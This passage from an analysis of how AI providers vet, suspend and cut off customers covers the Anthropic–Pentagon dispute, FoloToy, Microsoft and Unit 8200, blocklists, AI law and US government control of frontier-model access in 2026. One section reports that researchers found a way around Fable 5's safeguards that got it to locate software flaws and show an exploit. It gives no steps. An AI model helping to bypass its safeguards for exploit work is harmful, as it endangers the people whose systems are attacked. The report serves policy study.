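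### Has pressure worked?

There is little public evidence on whether pressure from providers gets customers to improve, partly because warnings and action plans are usually private. The OECD gives one relevant figure, though it concerns pressure from investors. From 2022, a coalition of investors approached 44 of the 150 companies in a digital inclusion benchmark, focusing on those with no public AI principles. By the benchmark's 2023 edition, 14 more companies had announced principles, bringing the total to 47. The OECD says the investors contributed to this increase.

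This is weak support for pressure by suppliers. The figures include no comparison with similar companies that the investors left alone, and many companies may have been writing AI principles in 2023 anyway. Announcing principles is also much cheaper than hiring clerks or rebuilding an agent's permissions. Investors also have other means of persuasion, such as voting against board members or selling their shares.

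Experience in older industries suggests that the threat has to be real. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which expelled no members in the 1990s, has a poor record on pollution, while the nuclear operators' institute, which was backed by a regulator, seems to have done much better. This difference fits the compliance condition, but the two industries differ in many other ways. AI providers could provide better evidence by publishing how many action plans they agree each year, how many customers meet the deadlines, and how many leave.

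### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two restrictions on how the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could use its model Claude. The department had more power than Anthropic and blacklisted it. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts.

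American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

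In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26.

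On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3, based on a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

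Anthropic argued mainly from what it knew about its product. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also believed that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation.

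The department denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. Writing for a think tank, Thayer (2026) supports the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, citing the operational uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

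A commander in combat can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone, so the department had reason to reject that arrangement. But this is a more direct reason to buy from another supplier than to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. If the department didn't want to do either of the prohibited things, keeping the restrictions would have had little practical effect on it. The dispute seems to have been largely about who had the right to set the restrictions.

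Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In California, District Judge Rita Lin first ruled for the company on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. She noted that the government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

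The appeals court in Washington, however, declined to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

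The two courts judged the danger very differently. Lin had found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems, and that the department tested each new model before use. Katsas was concerned with the model's design, which Anthropic does control. The department's tests reduce the risk from design but could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

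On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Law360 reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A bipartisan group of former officials supports the request and warns of a threat to all defence contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in DefenseScoop. The court had not decided by November 20, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

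The compliance condition helps explain why Anthropic had so little leverage. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns, and OpenAI soon announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The department still depended on Claude for a while, and gave itself up to six months to phase the model out. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department expected to finish moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic by that month. But Anthropic didn't use this dependence to bargain, and Amodei repeatedly offered during the negotiations to help the department switch to another supplier.

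The department could threaten Anthropic with much larger losses than Anthropic could threaten in return. Anthropic presented evidence that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the agreement was worth. Dropping the two prohibitions would have cost Anthropic little money, so the compliance condition, applied with the roles reversed, implies that it would have given in. Anthropic refused because it believed that dropping them would contradict its values. Because the condition includes only financial losses, a provider that relies on it will sometimes misjudge customers that resist on principle.

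Few of the usual steps were open to Anthropic. It had already spoken to the most senior people and exchanged draft contracts with them. It couldn't restrict features on systems it had no access to, and reporting the federal government to a federal regulator wasn't a realistic option. OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, criticises the guidance for not addressing governments as users and possible misusers of AI. Where domestic law may conflict with human-rights commitments, the guidance does advise companies to negotiate those commitments before deployment, and to consider staying out or withdrawing if they can't keep them. Anthropic had agreed its restrictions in advance, but the department reopened them, and Anthropic could then keep them only by giving up the customer.

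## Suspending or ending access

A provider that has run out of other ways to press a customer can withdraw one feature, stop one use, or suspend the whole account without ending the relationship. It should usually choose the smallest step that stops the harm.

### From one feature to the whole account

| Action | What happens to the second insurer | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature | Its agent loses the payment tool but can still read claims | One capability causes the danger, and the deployment is safe without it |
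| Suspending a use | The claims agent stops, but staff can still summarise meeting notes | No part of the deployment is safe until the customer repairs it |
| Suspending the account | All access stops for a limited time | The provider can't tell which uses are dangerous, for instance because the customer gave false answers |
| Permanent termination | The contract ends | The customer deliberately abused the model, forged evidence, or repeatedly failed to make essential repairs |

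The provider can take the narrower steps only if it can tell the customer's uses apart. If the insurer sends its claims and its meeting notes through the same API key, the provider may have to stop both. Anthropic largely avoids this problem in its cyber programme, because each tier applies only to certain workspaces or roles. A team that lost its tier could presumably keep using the ordinary models.

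A suspension also needs a review date and a test for lifting it, because without them the provider has in effect terminated the customer's access without having to justify doing so.

Whether a provider should suspend access before contacting the customer depends on how bad the harm could be, how likely the alarm is to be correct, and how much an outage would cost an innocent customer. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an alarm is correct, that real abuse would do $100,000 of harm a day, and that a suspension would cost an innocent customer $10,000 a day. Suspending at once prevents an expected $20,000 of harm a day at an expected cost of $8,000, so the provider should suspend first and call afterwards. If the customer is a hospital and an outage would cost $50,000 a day, the expected cost rises to $40,000, and the provider should call first or disable only part of the service. Irreversible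 harm, such as a child being burned, justifies acting on weaker evidence than this calculation would require.

### The OECD's last resort

The OECD calls disengagement a last resort. A company may consider it if attempts at mitigation have failed, if it thinks mitigation isn't feasible, or if the harm is severe. A provider therefore needn't agree on an action plan with a customer that uses its model for blackmail. But the OECD thinks staying engaged is often better when a customer is improving or has a realistic prospect of improving.

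Ending a business relationship can itself do harm, so the OECD wants companies to weigh the social, environmental and economic effects first and to consult the people affected. It also treats the company's leverage and how crucial the relationship is to the company as factors in the decision. The last factor could make a provider more patient with customers that pay it more.

The OECD acknowledges that the full implications of disengagement in AI are not yet understood, and asks for more research and consultation. It also warns that disengagement may be impossible, since only a handful of companies make general-purpose models or the chips that run them. That warning applies mostly to customers that can't leave a supplier. A provider can nearly always do without any one customer, and is more likely to stay because of a long contract or because ending access would endanger people who rely on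 the customer's service.

A company that can't end a business relationship should report the situation internally, keep monitoring the relationship, and reconsider when circumstances change. The OECD adds that the company may benefit from explaining publicly why it is staying and what pressure it is applying. For activities that are hard to stop, such as government services, the guidance recommends a plan to phase them out. A provider with a three-year contract to help a county assess welfare claims could start by giving caseworkers back the decisions that cut off someone's income.

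### An orderly exit from a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort patients' messages by urgency, book appointments and draft discharge letters. Two action plans have failed, nobody at the hospital checks how the agent sorts the messages, and the provider decides to leave. If it switched the service off on a Friday evening, a message about chest pain might wait unread until Monday. That could be worse than the agent's mistakes. A twelve-week exit might look like this:

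| Time | Provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Gives written notice with reasons, an end date and a way to appeal; stops the agent from rating messages as non-urgent | Assigns nurses to read the messages |
| Weeks 1–2 | Lists every account and key that still sends requests | Traces each one to a department and writes a manual procedure for it |
| Weeks 3–8 | Helps with data export | Tests a fallback model on old cases, then runs it alongside the old one |
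| Weeks 9–11 | Lowers usage limits in steps | Shuts down the agents one at a time; tells patients and staff |
| Week 12 | Ends access and deletes the data it has no duty to keep | Confirms that nothing still depends on the model |

The length of notice should depend on how long the hospital needs to replace the service, regardless of the contract's minimum. But longer notice prolongs the risk. If the agent underrates two urgent messages a month, three months' notice means about six more mistakes, so the provider restricts the agent on the first day.

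A different model will make different mistakes, so the hospital has to test the fallback. It could run the new model on 500 old messages whose urgency doctors have since established, and look closely at any that the model rates as less urgent than they were. The hospital will also need the manual procedures for when the fallback fails, and because a new model won't fix the lack of review that led the provider to withdraw access.

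The hospital should export its instructions to the model, its test cases, and the logs of past decisions, which a patient's lawyer may request years later. If it has fine-tuned a closed model, it usually can't move the fine-tuned version to another supplier, but it can reuse the training examples.

Agents are the hardest part to shut down safely, because access may end in the middle of a task. If an agent has cancelled a patient's old appointment but hasn't yet booked the new one, the patient is left with none. The hospital should first stop giving the agent new tasks, then let it finish the open ones or pass them to staff, and only then revoke the agent's access to medical records. If the hospital forgets that last step, somebody could steal the credential and use it. Patients need to know the date of the change and which number to call if nobody answers a message.

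A water or power utility would follow much the same order, but it should avoid making the change around storms and seasonal peaks. Operators who have let an agent schedule repairs for two years may also need to practice scheduling them themselves.

The notice should state how the hospital could regain access. For instance, named clinicians might have to review the agent's sorting, catch a set share of planted errors in two unannounced trials, and show that their posts are funded for a year. When a company has suspended an AI system that proved capable of harm, the OECD advises setting a high standard for redeploying it and testing it extensively, ideally with outsiders involved. The same standard would suit a returning customer. The provider should also treat the hospital as a new applicant and monitor it more closely for a while, as the International Finance Corporation does with former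 clients that left with poor ratings.

If someone is actively abusing an account that a hospital uses for patient messages, for example to write ransomware, the provider should revoke the key within minutes, without notice, and preserve the records for investigators. It should then find out who was responsible. If it was a thief, patient messages can resume once the hospital has a new key. If it was an employee, the hospital can remove that person's access. The provider has reason to close the whole account only if the hospital's managers were involved, and even then patients would need another way to reach a doctor.

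### OpenAI and FoloToy

OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma teddy bear, after the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), its 40th annual report on toy safety. PIRG had examined four AI toys, according to Combs (2025), and Kumma had discussed sexual topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. The evidence came from outsiders who had talked to the finished product. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report was published and didn't disclose the terms, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

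OpenAI withdrew FoloToy's access to its models for violating policies that forbid using them to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". But the suspension couldn't address everything PIRG had found, because FoloToy offered a choice of models for the bear. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the bear explained sexual fetishes when using its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but gave the advice on finding knives, pills and matches in tests with a model from the French company Mistral.

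FoloToy announced it would stop selling its toys and audit their safety. Later in November it resumed sales after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Futurism that a week seemed short.

Accounts differ on which supplier FoloToy used next. According to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, the company's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the choices in FoloToy's web portal. Both accounts may be right, since the portal offered several models. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored access.

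The bear had improved when PIRG retested it in December 2025, and no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks. A year later it cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Among the seven chatbot toys PIRG tested that year, a panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to find knives, and a bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a detailed review after the first tests.

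The contrast with Alilo is some evidence that losing access makes a company take repairs seriously, but two toymakers are too few to be sure. FoloToy also suffered bad publicity and lost sales shortly before the holidays, and replacing GPT-4o may have fixed much of the problem. If OpenAI did restore access in November, it did so before PIRG's retest, so it must have relied on FoloToy's own audit or on tests that neither company published.

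### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft withdrew a smaller part of its service from a much larger customer. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such use. On August 15, the company announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy (Microsoft, 2025).

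Microsoft's president Brad Smith (2025) explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers used the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They didn't open the unit's stored data, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The company's records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services, but its cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

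A provider can therefore justify a partial suspension without reading a customer's data. But Microsoft needed outsiders to tell it where to look. Brad Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft made its announcement seven weeks after the August story, and by then the unit had apparently moved its data. Sources told the Guardian that the unit took as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the story and planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to AURDIP's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a copy of the newspaper's report. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft Disables Cloud Services for Israeli Intel Unit Citing Surveillance Misuse* reports that Israeli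 officials later confirmed the unit had backed up its data before it lost access.

AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that the military also kept other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft wouldn't say how it would stop the unit's work from moving to them. A spokesperson for the employee campaign No Azure for Apartheid complained that the "vast majority" of the contract remained intact (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But Microsoft's published findings supported a narrower step than ending the whole contract, which would also have ended services that nobody had linked to surveillance. The unit may have lost time and money, but no public evidence shows that the withdrawal reduced the surveillance.

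The case changed how Microsoft vets customers. In June 2026 the company announced stricter human-rights checks on security bodies around the world and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to Edelson (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet.

### When the customer goes elsewhere

The main objection to termination is that the customer can move to another supplier, as FoloToy and Unit 8200 both seem to have done within weeks. The new supplier may scrutinize the customer less, or the customer may switch to an open-weight model. Either way, the old provider can no longer see the deployment or press the customer to fix it.

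If the provider considers only the harm this customer does, termination helps when

chance that the customer continues elsewhere × harm it does there < harm it does if the provider stays

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the second insurer would take its faulty agent to another supplier. It would then make 120 bad payments a year instead of 100, because the new supplier monitors nothing. Ending access would therefore lead to an average of 84 bad payments a year. If the provider keeps serving the insurer and has an even chance of getting repairs that cut bad payments from 100 to ten a year, the average is 55, so it should stay. After several failed plans, the chance of repairs may be down to one in ten. Staying then leads to an average of 91 bad payments, and ending access is slightly better. On these invented figures, the OECD is right to put mitigation first and to let a provider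 eventually end access.

Preventing seven bad payments a year is a small gain, but other customers will notice whether the provider carries out its threats. If this leads just one similar insurer to make its repairs, it prevents another 90.

Banks have more experience with displacement. In the 2010s many closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms and charities working in war zones, instead of judging each one separately, a practice called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of Dahabshiil, a large money-transfer firm serving Somalia, where many families live on money from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil won a court injunction, and a settlement the next year gave it time to make other arrangements.

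The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, warned in 2014 that wholesale account closures could push people into channels with little or no regulation. The US Treasury expressed the same concern in its 2023 strategy on de-risking and identified profitability as a main reason for the closures. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American non-profits that worked abroad reported trouble with banking, and some had resorted to carrying cash. Cash is harder to trace than a bank transfer, so de-risking probably hid some payments from the authorities. It is much less clear whether it increased or reduced crime, because money outside the banks is hard to measure.

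An AI provider would repeat the banks' mistake if it responded to Kumma by banning every toymaker, including those that test their toys properly. A company that loses access to a closed model may also find it easier to switch than a charity that loses its bank account. The charity has to use something slower and more dangerous, but an open model may do the company's job equally well.

Termination is most likely to reduce harm when the customer can't quickly replace what it loses. A criminal group that loses access to a restricted cyber model can't immediately download an equally good one, and defenders can use the months before it finds a replacement to fix flaws. Even a few weeks' delay matters for a dangerous toy that sells mainly in December. A customer that relied on the provider's engineers may be unable to rebuild its agent at all.

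Ending access helps least when the danger comes from the customer's own carelessness and an adequate substitute is cheap, because the customer will be just as careless with the substitute. The provider may still have to end access to stop contributing to the harm itself, and it should then tell the insurance regulator what it found.

### Blocklists, wrongful bans and appeals

If customers escape scrutiny by switching providers, the providers could tell one another whom they have cut off. The card industry already does this. When a bank that handles card payments drops a merchant for reasons such as fraud, it adds the merchant to MATCH, a Mastercard database that other banks check before accepting new merchants. An entry normally lasts five years, but if the merchant was listed for failing to meet the industry's data security standard, Mastercard can remove the entry early if the bank confirms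 that the merchant now complies.

An AI blocklist should make the same distinction between misconduct and a lack of capacity. A customer that forged its identity documents may deserve five years on the list, while the second insurer should come off it once its clerks pass a test. Each entry would need a stated ground, supporting evidence and an expiry date, and the customer should know about it. The list would also have to cover owners as well as company names, because a banned firm can quickly register a new company. Listing owners makes it more likely that the list will include people who did nothing wrong, such as a minority investor. Competition and privacy law may also limit what providers can share.

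Wrongful bans are hard to avoid when abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 18,000 customers, of whom 90 are abusing its model. An automatic system detects 90 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 81 abusers and 179 innocent customers, so if the provider banned them all, more than two-thirds of the bans would be wrong. If a human reviewer then cleared nine in ten of the innocent customers and mistakenly cleared one in ten of the abusers, the provider would ban about 73 abusers and 18 innocent customers, and about one in five bans would still be wrong. If providers shared a blocklist, those 18 companies could lose access to every participating provider because of one provider's mistake. A provider should therefore add a customer to a shared blocklist only after the time for an appeal has passed, except where the abuse is severe and the evidence strong.

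Somebody who didn't make the original decision should hear a customer's appeal, especially if the provider gains commercially from the ban. A hospital whose agent has been suspended needs an answer within a day or two, while a firm that has lost an experimental feature can wait longer. The provider should give the customer enough detail to respond, such as the dates and type of activity, without explaining how its detection works. In doubtful cases, it could restore a restricted service until it decides. It should also publish how many bans it overturns, though a low number may only mean that customers didn't appeal because the process was too slow.

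Some monitoring arrangements make appeals harder to judge. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, for example, a customer that appeals may have to share the flagged content to make its case. An innocent company with good logs can show what its agent was doing and who approved it, but one that keeps no other records may have little to offer beyond the flagged conversation.

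## Who should decide: law, government lists and private discretion

A customer whose appeal fails can rarely ask anyone outside the provider to reverse the decision, because the main AI laws hardly address how providers choose their customers. Even so, in 2026 the US government helped decide who could use the strongest models, and it has not published its criteria.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois mostly require providers to inform customers, regulators or the public. They don't expressly require a provider to assess whether a customer can manage its deployment.

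The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on suppliers and customers. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build it into their own systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits. Under Article 25, a customer that turns a general-purpose system into a "high-risk" one, such as a tool for screening job applicants, takes on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider. The original supplier must help that customer by providing information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

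Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties are part of what a customer must be able to do to manage the risks of its deployment. The Act does not require the model's provider to check that customers meet them. It originally set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

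Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring vetting. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, including risks from the models' use. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can help companies show that they comply. The code's safety chapter gives limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a mitigation. Signatories can choose other mitigations, though, and the code doesn't specify what vetting should cover.

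California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such state requirement according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the audits will examine the developer, auditors may have little reason to review its customer files unless its framework promises to vet customers.

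In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal rested partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Commerce apparently never issued a final rule.

| Law | Duty to inform | Duty to vet customers |
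|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 25 and 53 | Give customers documentation and, for some high-risk uses, technical help | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Report serious incidents to the authorities | No express duty; vetted access is one possible mitigation |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publish a framework; report incidents | None, unless the developer's own framework promises it |
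| 2024 US cloud proposal | Would have required reports on some foreign training runs | Would have required identity checks on foreign customers |
| US sanctions and export controls | Varies | No general duty, but supplying a forbidden customer is illegal |

Sanctions and export controls give providers a strong reason to check who their customers are, but they don't concern whether a customer keeps logs. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to remove two of Anthropic's models from the market.

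### How the US government came to choose customers

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for using a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get them, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order doesn't define a trusted partner. It also states that nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing models.

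Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a much stronger power, an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. A provider that knew more about its users might have been able to keep serving some of them.

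The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Less capable models found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

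The government published neither the directive nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's most likely legal basis. Commerce regularly uses that law to send chip companies private letters about particular buyers, but an order covering every foreign national anywhere was unprecedented.

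On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that these partners include more than 100 companies and institutions, but GovConWire notes that Commerce gave neither a number nor the criteria.

The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request. Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. In its public announcement, OpenAI described partners whose participation it had "shared with the government" (Fortune, 2026). In a memo to employees, its chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval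 for each customer. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

These restrictions were brief. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, Fable 5 returned the next day, and OpenAI was able to release GPT-5.6 generally in July. But *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 17, 2026) reported that the government would have to approve the partners for future releases. One of its anonymous sources said a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and said companies alone decide their timing and scope.

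The official may be right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to agree to the request. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, so refusing would have looked risky.

In August the White House finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, and shared it only with the companies taking part. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, so a company that fails to become a trusted partner can download an open model a few months behind the closed ones, and the government will have no say in how the company uses it.

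### Complaints about the list

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected in June that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). She complained that no law, settled process or outside oversight governed the choice. Critics who otherwise disagree about regulation have made similar points. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the June order a step in the right direction, but told SecurityWeek he was worried that it was unclear how the government would choose trusted partners.

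After the August meeting, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears burdensome rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both comments appear in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Smaller developers also worried that customers might come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed, which would benefit the largest companies. Three of those companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had helped shape the rules by reviewing a draft and sending the White House joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

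Would-be partners were also confused. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that nobody can properly assess an organisation's eligibility without established criteria.

Without published criteria, nobody outside the process can tell whether the government considers an organisation's capacity to manage risk. A trusted partner might be an organisation with good security, one that runs something important, or one with political connections in Washington. A rejected hospital couldn't tell whether to improve its logging or wait. The government could publish the general standards that partners must meet while keeping secret its thresholds for cyber capability and the list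 of who has the strongest tools, since either could help an adversary.

Since the summer, customers have again usually gained access through the companies' own programmes. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak programme, with wider release due within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs security teams and life scientists to the company's verification programmes. The government helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest cyber tier, but the extent to which it still examines other customers' names isn't public.

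### Three answers to who should decide

Providers have the best claim to judge what their models can do. They can also see the traffic, revoke a stolen key within minutes and build conditions into their software. The Fable affair supports their claim. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government withdrew a model used by many people because of a technique that exposed nothing dangerous. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models didn't share. When several providers decide separately, a company that one of them wrongly refuses can apply to another, so one provider's mistake does less damage.

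But providers know much less about hospitals or insurers than about models, and they earn money from the customers they approve. The providers that let PIRG's testers sign up without asking them any real questions could have asked, so they failed because they lacked the motive.

The argument for having government decide is mainly about authority. If a provider lets one electricity company search its own systems for flaws months before another can, the people who depend on the second company bear the risk, though they never dealt with the provider and can't vote out its managers. A legislature can set criteria in public, and a court can reverse an official who ignores them. A government may also know from its intelligence services that a respectable-looking applicant is a front, and it can stop a rejected customer from going to another provider.

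Anthropic accepts much of this. Even while protesting the June directive, it wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. The events of 2026 fell well short of that, so we can learn little from them about how a proper statute would work, but they do show that it would need to prevent conflicts of interest. The government decided who could have AI while being a major customer for it, and it was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use. Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service also invites Congress to consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release.

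A third view is that customers should answer for their own deployments under ordinary law, with little vetting by suppliers. If an insurer wrongly refuses claims, its policyholders can already sue and its regulator can take action. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316 stops companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

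This approach puts the pressure on the customer, who can fix problems most easily. The insurer knows what its agent can delete and can quickly hire another clerk, while the provider would have to spend hours learning things the insurer already knows. Nobody expects a lorry manufacturer to check whether a haulage firm rests its drivers. This approach also spares small applicants from having to prove themselves to every supplier.

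Ordinary law is weak when the customer can't pay for the harm it does. A start-up with $2 million in assets that could cause $50 million of damage can lose at most 4 per cent of that amount, so it has too little reason to prevent the damage. Compulsory insurance would help by giving an insurer a reason to examine the start-up. Liability does even less to deter criminals who expect to escape it, and it can't undo a death.

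These arguments are strongest for different deployments. Ordinary law seems well suited to an agent that summarises meetings or pays small claims, with a short questionnaire from the provider to find the exceptions. Waiting for a lawsuit is inadequate for a model that can attack a power grid, and the choice of who gets such a model affects too many people for the provider and customer to make it between themselves. A legislature could set the criteria for access and a way to appeal, and providers could apply the criteria because they know the model.

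### When the customer is a rival

A provider's discretion is hardest to trust when the applicant competes with it. Anthropic made two decisions in 2025 that illustrate the problem.

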